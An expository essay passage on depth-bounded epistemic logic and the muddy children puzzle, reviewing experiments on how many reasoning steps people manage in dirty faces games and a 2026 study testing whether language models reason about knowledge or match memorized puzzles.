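*Depth-bounded epistemic logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) replaces the list of chains with a number for each agent at each world, called the agent's depth. The *modal depth* of a formula is the largest number of K's nested inside one another. Agent a knows p if p is true at every world she cannot rule out *and* her depth is at least the modal depth of p. With depth 0, Ann can know that Bob is muddy. She needs depth 1 to know that Bob knows something about the mud, and depth 2 to know that Bob knows that Carol knows it.

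Agents with too little depth for an announcement do not understand it. The model keeps one copy of every world, in which no announcement has been made, and adds a second copy of the worlds where the announcement is true. Only agents with enough depth can tell the two copies apart, and understanding the announcement reduces their depth by the depth of the statement.

The father's statement has depth 0, so every child takes it in. "Nobody knows that she is muddy" has depth 1, so each silence uses up one unit of depth. Suppose all three children are muddy and their starting depths are common knowledge. These rules give the following results:

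| Ann's depth | Bob's depth | Carol's depth | Who answers at the third question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | all three |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | only Ann |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | nobody |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | nobody |

In the second row, Ann and Bob can learn from the first silence, but Carol cannot. If Ann were clean, Bob would learn from that silence that he was muddy, and he would answer at the second question. He stays silent, so Ann concludes that she is muddy. Bob has no depth left, so he learns nothing from the second silence.

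In the third row, Ann can reason just as deeply, but she learns nothing from Bob and Carol's silence at the second question, because they would have stayed silent even if she were clean. If she were clean but overestimated Bob, thinking he had depth 1, she would wrongly take his second silence as proof that she was muddy, much as she misread his silence when she did not know he had slept through the father's statement.

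Arthaud and Rinard prove bounds for a version in which the children speak in turn. With k muddy children, the one who finds out that she is muddy must have depth at least k − 1 and know that she does, since otherwise she cannot rule out having missed something. These conditions suffice if she also knows that another muddy child has depth at least k − 2, knows that this child knows that a third has depth at least k − 3, and so on. For three children this agrees with Kline, whose chain of three agents includes Ann herself.

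Keeping two copies of the worlds complicates the logic, but Arthaud and Rinard found problems with both simpler methods they tried. In the first, every announcement reduces everyone's depth, so a shallow child's depth can fall below zero, and she then knows nothing, not even the truths of logic. In the second, an announcement cuts only the links of agents who are deep enough for it, and knowledge can leak to agents who are not. For example, suppose someone announces that Bob knows that Carol does not know she is muddy. Bob has depth 1 and cannot take this in, but he still comes to know what Ann has concluded from it.

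Ordinary public announcements only shrink a model, but each of these announcements can almost double it. Checking whether a formula is true also becomes NP-hard. Even with the cap, agents keep much of their logical omniscience. A child of depth 0 cannot think about anyone's knowledge, but she still knows every logical consequence of the plain facts she knows.

Even so, a single number for each child lets us make definite predictions about who will answer and when, which awareness sets do not. A cap on reasoning depth can also help a machine plan. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) describes a planner that reasons only to a chosen depth b, so it can merge worlds that differ only at greater depths. It finds a plan whenever depth b is enough for one, and raising b step by step eventually finds a plan if one exists. But each increase in b adds another level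 of exponentiation to the worst-case running time.

### What counts as depth, and what happens beyond it

Top, Jonker and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Theory of Mind Models Based on Public Announcement Logic*, count only shifts from one agent's point of view to another's when they assign levels of reasoning. "Ann knows that she knows that she knows" adds no levels, because Ann never has to take anyone else's perspective. An agent at level 2 assumes that the others are at level 1 and that they assume she is at level 0.

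Level-0 agents reason as if the other agents had no links. By the truth clause, an agent without links knows everything, so a level-0 agent takes everyone else to be all-knowing. Top and colleagues compare this to young children who may think their parents know everything. Minculescu (2024), in *Cutting Cheryl's Birthday cake*, finds this counterintuitive because the others would then also know contradictions.

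Her own proposal is that people shorten a statement that is too deep for them instead of ignoring it. They remove K's from the front or the back until they can handle what is left. In Cheryl's Birthday, Albert says he knows that Bernard does not know the date. A listener who can handle only one K might drop the first and hear "Bernard does not know the date". That weaker statement would not let Bernard work out the date, so when he says he now knows it, the listener would have no possible date left. A listener who ignored Albert's statement would instead think that Bernard had been told 18 or 19, and that the birthday was 18 June or 19 May.

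## How far do people and language models get with this reasoning?

If people can reason only a limited number of steps about each other's knowledge, some muddy children should stay silent at the question where perfect reasoners would answer. Economists study how many steps people manage using the dirty faces game, a version of the puzzle played for money.

### The puzzle as a paid game

In the two-player version, a computer decides at random whether Ann's and Bob's faces are clean or dirty. Each sees the other's face but not their own. If at least one face is dirty, both are told so. In each period, they simultaneously choose to wait or to claim that their own face is dirty. The game ends once somebody claims, or after a fixed number of periods. A correct claim earns money, a false claim costs more than a correct one earns, and waiting earns nothing.

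If Ann sees a clean face, she knows at once that her own is dirty, which takes one step of reasoning. If she sees a dirty face, she should wait. If Bob waits too, she can reason as two muddy children do and claim in the second period that her own face is dirty, which takes two steps. With more players, someone who sees m dirty faces needs m + 1 steps.

In 2001, Roberto Weber ran the first experiments with this game on students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (Lin, 2025) reports that half of them failed the two-step case. The economist Colin Camerer thought this was a plausible upper limit for most people in abstract games, because Caltech selects students who are good at such puzzles, and the students know this about each other.

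In Weber's design, however, a player who had worked out her own type lost nothing by revealing it one period late, as Bayer and Renou (2016) point out in *Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory*. Bob's silence in the first period therefore did not prove that he saw a dirty face, since he might have known his type and waited. Weber also assumed that when a false claim ended a game early, the other players who had been right so far would have stayed right, although most mistakes come at the last decision.

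Ralph Bayer and Mickey Chan repeated the experiment, leaving out players whose games other players had ended early. In their three-player version of Weber's game, only 10.6% of players got the two-step case right, and 5.3% got the three-step case right. When Bayer and Chan changed the payoffs so that a player who knew the answer did best by giving it immediately, these figures rose to 39.7% and 19.1%.

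In the two-player game Lin describes, each face is dirty with probability 2/3. A player who correctly claims to have a dirty face earns 100 points, a player who claims it falsely loses 400, and both amounts shrink by a fifth each period. Players who see a dirty face and claim in the first period therefore lose about 67 points on average, but 21% of players in that position did so. Of those who saw a clean face, 94% claimed in the first period. When both players waited, 62% of those who saw a dirty face claimed in the second period.

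The other 38% should have claimed too. Only 6% of players failed to react to a clean face in the first period, so after Bob has waited, the probability that Ann's face is dirty is about 97%, and claiming would earn her about 66 points on average. If Ann holds back because she thinks Bob may have seen a clean face and failed to react, she underestimates his reasoning.

### Playing with computers that do not make mistakes

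When Ann fails to claim, we cannot tell from her choice whether she missed the inference or understood it but did not trust Bob. Bayer and Renou therefore replaced the other players with computers.

Each of their 249 participants, mostly students in Adelaide, played with three computer players. Everyone had a red or a white hat and could see all the others. At each question, a player could answer "red", "white" or "I cannot possibly know". The instructions stressed that the computers always chose the logically correct answer, and a message on the screen reminded participants that at least one hat was red. Participants had no reason to distrust the computers, and presumably none to be generous or spiteful towards them. (Weber had reported that some of his subjects sabotaged others out of spite.)

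The puzzle stopped at a participant's first wrong answer. Otherwise, a participant with the only red hat who said she could not know its colour would have misled the computers into announcing that their own white hats were red.

Participants solved 99% of the puzzles that needed one step, 75% of those that needed two, 44% of those that needed three and 40% of those that needed four. If everyone who can solve puzzles with more steps can also solve those with fewer, these rates add up to an average depth of 2.6 steps, which fits Bayer and Renou's estimate of two to three.

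But few people are near this average. On the same assumption, 24% of participants stop at one step, 31% at two and only 4% at three, while 40% can do four or more. Bayer and Renou conclude that people who solve the three-step puzzle have mostly understood the general principle and can also apply it to four. In the data, success at three steps correlates more closely with success at four than success at two does with either.

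Practice also helped. Participants were 9 to 15 percentage points more likely to solve a puzzle the second time they saw it, and they improved even without being told whether their first answer was right. A separate group of 129 people each attempted only one puzzle. After adjusting for puzzle difficulty, their success rate was 25 to 30 percentage points below that of people who worked through the puzzles in order of difficulty with feedback. The figure of two to three steps therefore applies to people who have had a chance to get used to the puzzle.

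Bayer and Renou compare their results with those of Bayer and Chan and suggest that many players in the earlier experiments failed because they doubted others, not because they could not reason. The comparison is indirect, though, because the two studies had different participants, numbers of players and payments.

### The same people with computers and with each other

In *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games*, Grehl and Tutić (2015) had the same 269 participants in Leipzig play both with an algorithm and with each other. Some began with the algorithm and others with people, and nobody received feedback between rounds. The participants knew that the algorithm's choices were logically correct and based on the assumption that theirs would be too.

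| Steps needed | Bayer and Chan's revised game, with people | Bayer and Renou, with computers | Grehl and Tutić, with an algorithm | Grehl and Tutić, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 99% | 95% | 78% |
| 2 | 40% | 75% | 49% | 70% |
| 3 | 19% | 44% | 21% | 22% |
| 4 | not tested | 40% | 12% | 7% |

Overall, participants solved 37% of the games they played with the algorithm and 42% of those they played with people. If doubt about others had held them back, they should have done better with the algorithm than with people. Grehl and Tutić conclude that such doubt explains none of the failures in this game.

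This conclusion is probably too strong. The figures for games with people leave out most games in which a player with a dirty face made a visible mistake, because the theory often has no clear answer after such a mistake. In the remaining games, the other players gave less cause for doubt.

The payments may also partly explain the low scores with the algorithm. A correct answer earned a lottery ticket with a 50-cent prize. The ticket's chance of winning fell by five percentage points each time the player had said that she did not know, but someone who said so at all six turns still got a ticket with a 60% chance. Solving a four-step puzzle on time was therefore worth only 12.5 cents more on average than never answering. In most of Bayer and Renou's sessions, a participant who failed to answer on time lost 2.50 Australian dollars.

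The two experiments also differ on whether the puzzle is harder for players with dirty faces. Ann needs the same number of steps whether her own face is clean or dirty, as long as she sees the same number of dirty faces. If her face is clean, she learns this when the players with dirty faces announce that they know. If it is dirty, she has to learn it from their failure to announce anything. With the algorithm, Grehl and Tutić's participants solved 32% of the three-step puzzles when their own face was clean but only 11% when it was dirty. Grehl and Tutić suggest that hearing others say they know prompts people to ask how, while hearing "I don't know" does not. Bayer and Renou found no significant difference between clean and dirty faces among participants who solved a single puzzle.

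In the one-step case, someone who sees only clean faces does not need to trust anybody, yet 95% of participants answered correctly when playing with the algorithm and only 78% when playing with people. Grehl and Tutić think the rest pretended not to know in order to make other players believe their own faces were dirty too. They gave up 2.5 cents on average by doing so. Of the 92 people exposed to this trick, 71 fell for it and answered incorrectly, although they had drawn exactly the conclusion that follows from the theory.

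Grehl and Tutić also tested reasoning that does not depend on what anyone knows. In the "hit game", a participant and an algorithm take turns adding a small number to a running total, and whoever reaches a target first wins. The participant can always force a win by working backwards from the target. Nearly everyone could handle two steps of this reasoning, but only 6% could reliably handle three and nobody could handle four. People who did well in this game also tended to do well in the dirty faces game. Part of the difficulty of the muddy children puzzle may therefore come from long chains of reasoning in general, rather than from reasoning about other people's thoughts.

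### Evidence from other games that doubt matters

Doubt about other players' rationality plays a larger role in experiments with other games. Chen, Fong and Lin report in *Measuring higher-order rationality with belief control* that people consistently reason more deeply when paired with robots they know to be rational than when paired with people.

In *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) separate the two explanations without using computer players. They distinguish between believing that someone is *rational*, meaning she does what is best given her beliefs, and believing only that she is *strategic*, meaning she has some method of choosing.

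In their introductory example, Ann and Bob play two games, each with the actions a, b, c and d. In the second game, Ann's actions have the same payoffs as in the first but with the labels shuffled. Whatever Bob does, her best action is a in the first game and d in the second. Bob's payoffs are the same in both games:

| Ann's action | Bob gets, if he plays a | if he plays b | if he plays c | if he plays d |
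|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays a | 8 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| Ann plays b | 14 | 4 | 17 | 6 |
| Ann plays c | 4 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Ann plays d | 18 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

If Bob is certain that Ann is rational, he plays b in the first game and a in the second. If he thinks she has no method, he expects her to behave the same way in both games, so he plays the same action in both.

Bob might instead think there is a one in five chance that Ann simply looks for an action that could pay 6, her lucky number. This would lead her to play c in the first game and a in the second. Bob's best choice in the first game is then d, which gives him 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 20 = 15.2 on average, compared with 13.2 for b. In the second game he still plays a. His choices differ between the games, so he is thinking about how Ann chooses, but they are not the choices of someone who is certain that she is rational.

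The experiment used more elaborate games of this kind. At least 60% of participants reasoned further about the others' methods than about the others' rationality, so a limited ability to think about other people's thoughts cannot explain why these participants stopped assuming rationality where they did. On average, they earned more than the rest.

The method assumes that everyone chooses rationally given their beliefs, and it concerns matrix games, in which nobody has to learn from silence. It shows that doubt can limit people's reasoning even when they are able to reason further. In the dirty faces game, experiments with computers show that many people fail even without any reason to doubt, but we cannot yet say how many more failures doubt causes.

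### Players who think others reason less deeply

Many economists explain such results with *level-k* models. A level-0 player does not reason about the game and in most versions chooses at random. A level-1 player plays the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player plays the best response to level-1 players, and so on. In the related *cognitive hierarchy* model, a player at level k believes the others are spread over all the lower levels. In both models, players above level 0 are rational but underestimate how far the others reason.

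These models usually place people at low levels. *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* (Frey and Goldstone, 2013) reports that people used about two steps in a game that rewards thinking exactly one step ahead of the group, and that they added roughly half a step with each session. But a person's observed level can understate her ability, because someone who can reason ten steps ahead should still play at level 2 if she expects everyone else to play at level 1.

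Lin applies a version of the cognitive hierarchy in which players learn about each other's levels as the game goes on. It predicts that people will behave differently in two forms of the dirty faces game that standard theory treats as equivalent. He tested this with 118 students at the University of California, Irvine, who played two-player games of up to five periods. One group decided period by period. In the second group, each player saw the other's face and then chose a plan for the whole game, either to claim in a particular period or always to wait, which a computer carried out.

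| When the other player's face was dirty | Period by period | Plan in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed in period 2, among those who had not claimed in period 1 | 60.0% | 22.3% |
| Always waited | 13.9% | 36.7% |

When the other player's face was clean, the two groups behaved alike, and over 80% claimed in the first period.

For the agents of public announcement logic, the two forms would be the same. By the logic's central law, Ann will know that her face is dirty after Bob waits if and only if she already knows that, if he waits, it must be dirty. She can therefore put "claim in period 2" in her plan before he acts. Many real players seem to draw the conclusion when they have seen the other player wait, but not when they only imagine it. Similarly, Grehl and Tutić found that extra thinking time helped their participants only at the turn when the answer first became available. The average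 of 16 seconds they spent on each earlier turn did not help.

Lin's explanation starts with the level-0 players. If they decide period by period, they wait in the first period with probability 1/2. If they pick one of the six plans at random, they wait with probability 5/6, since only one plan is to claim immediately. Bob's waiting is weaker evidence in the second case, because a level-0 player would probably have waited anyway.

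Suppose that in one of the experiment's games, Ann is at level 2 and sees that Bob's face is dirty. At first, she thinks her own face is dirty with probability 2/3. Lin estimates from Bayer and Chan's data that 28% of players are at level 0 and 36% at level 1. Ann assumes Bob is at one of these two levels, so she gives a 44% chance that he is at level 0 and chooses at random. Otherwise he is at level 1 and waits only if her face is dirty. A correct claim in period 1 earns 0.225 and a false one loses 1, and both amounts fall by 40% with each further period.

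| After Bob waits in period 1 | Period by period | Plan in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, for Ann, that her face is dirty | 88% | 83% |
| Expected payoff of claiming in period 2 | 0.044 | 0.013 |
| Expected payoff of waiting and claiming in period 3 | 0.039 | 0.015 |

In the first form, Ann claims in period 2, but in the second she does slightly better by waiting for more evidence. With perfect reasoners, Bob's waiting would raise the probability to 100% in both forms, and she would have no reason to delay.

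For this game, the model predicted that the share of players who claimed in period 2 would be 31.2 percentage points higher in the period-by-period form than under advance planning, and the actual difference was 30.8 points. Its predictions were much less accurate for the other five games. In four of them it predicted differences of 3 to 7 points, and Lin observed 30 to 43. In the last it predicted that the share would be 19 points higher under advance planning, but it was 43 points higher in the period-by-period form. The model correctly predicts that the form of the game matters, but it greatly underestimates the effect in most of the games.

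Lin compares his model with models in which players respond noisily to payoffs or fail to see how other players' actions depend on what those players know. His model fits the data better than these when players plan in advance, but when they play period by period, it fits better only if its players also make noisy choices. Lin also finds some evidence that players who planned in advance did not understand how Bob's action depended on the face he saw. This would fit the simpler explanation that it is harder to learn from an imagined silence than from a real one.

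Response times also suggest that "always wait" is often a shortcut. People who planned to claim took longer the later the period they chose, from an average of 12 seconds for period 1 to 23 for period 5, but those who planned to always wait took only 14 seconds.

### Fitting the logic to card players

Logicians have also fitted restricted versions of their own models to people's answers. Top and colleagues, who define levels by the number of changes of perspective between agents, used data that Cedegao, Ham and Holliday had collected with a card game called Aces and Eights. Each of three players receives two cards from a pack of four aces and four eights, and sees the other players' cards but not their own. The players take turns saying whether they know their own cards.

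Suppose Ann sees that Bob has two aces and Carol has two eights. Carol says that she does not know her cards. If Ann also had two aces, Carol would see all four aces and know that her own cards were eights, so Ann does not have two aces. Bob then says that he does not know his cards either, so by the same reasoning Ann does not have two eights and must have one of each.

Top and colleagues could describe about three-quarters of the participants' decisions with their levels, which is a good result for models that don't allow for random slips. They estimated that most participants were at level 2. This is slightly higher than in many economics experiments, perhaps because players in this game only have to say what they know and have no payoffs to weigh.

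### Language models and the counting rule

In the standard muddy children puzzle, a child can give every answer correctly without thinking about what anyone knows. If she sees m muddy faces, she says "I don't know" m times. She then says she is clean if the muddy children have just announced that they knew, and muddy otherwise.

A correct answer therefore shows that someone has a method that works for this puzzle, but not which method. This may be why so few of Bayer and Renou's participants stopped at three steps. Once people have found the rule, a fourth muddy face only requires them to wait for one more question. Correct answers to the earlier questions reveal even less, because a completely confused player is also likely to say that she cannot know. For this reason, Bayer and Renou based their statistical analysis on whether participants solved the whole puzzle.

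The training data of language models almost certainly includes the puzzle and its solution. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) therefore ask in *Beyond Memorization* whether a model works out what the agents know or matches the puzzle to one whose solution it has learned. They call this matching *reduction*, and treat memorization as the special case in which the two puzzles are identical.

Each prompt describes the model as one of ten agents and gives it the public announcement, what it sees and everyone's earlier answers. The prompt then asks about the model's own status at the first round in which it could know, so the right answer is always "yes" or "no". To make reduction harder, some versions replace the children with gymnasts who have or have not reached a final, or with patients waiting for test results, while others let each agent see only a random selection of agents, listed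 in a table that the model receives.

The counting rule fails under the second change. Suppose Ann sees mud on Bob but he cannot see her. She can learn nothing about her own forehead from his silence, just as she could learn nothing from it when he was asleep. Solving such a puzzle requires keeping track of who sees whom. Gabay and colleagues compute the correct solutions with a program that deletes possible worlds after each round of answers.

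The test covered nine models. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, Mistral Small and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 46% and 52% on the ordinary muddy children puzzle, where guessing between "yes" and "no" would give about 50%. The table shows how the other four did. The scores are macro-F1, which combines the share of true "yes" and "no" cases a model finds with the share of its "yes" and "no" answers that are right. A perfect score is 1, or 100%.

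| Model | Familiar stories, sees all others | New stories, sees all others | Familiar stories, random view | New stories, random view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

A new story makes little difference when the agents see everyone else, so the models are not just repeating a text about mud. Changing who sees whom makes a large difference to all four. (Their low scores need not mean that they guessed, because answering "I don't know" too often also lowers the score.)

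Gabay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro another version of the tests, which included rounds where "I don't know" was the right answer. They measured its accuracy and read a hundred samples of its written reasoning for each type of puzzle.

| Puzzle | Accuracy | Reasoning that relied on a known puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Muddy children | 97.6% | 62% |
| Gymnasts | 96.7% | 54% |
| Gymnasts with random views | 66.8% | 15% |

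With random views, the model more often wrote about possible worlds and even Kripke models, but it made more mistakes. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the model succeeds by reduction and struggles when it has to reason about knowledge. They also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produces its answer.

Another difficulty with their conclusion is that some versions of the puzzle take more work than others. They argue that a model that really reasons about knowledge should do equally well on all versions, because the underlying logic is the same. But when everyone sees everyone else, counting is enough. With random views, the solver has to apply a table of a hundred entries to each of the 56 worlds in which at least eight of ten agents are muddy, and repeat this for each round. A careful person who understood the puzzle perfectly would also make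 more mistakes on this version. Testing random views with only three or four agents could help show whether models fail at the reasoning or at the amount of calculation, because the counting rule still fails there but there is little to calculate.

The scores near 50% also need careful interpretation. The instructions require the answer on the first line, before the explanation, so a model that does not reason before replying has to answer before working through the problem. This may be why Claude Opus 4.6 did no better than the much older GPT-4. Stronger models have since replaced all nine, and these results do not measure how well the new ones handle random views.
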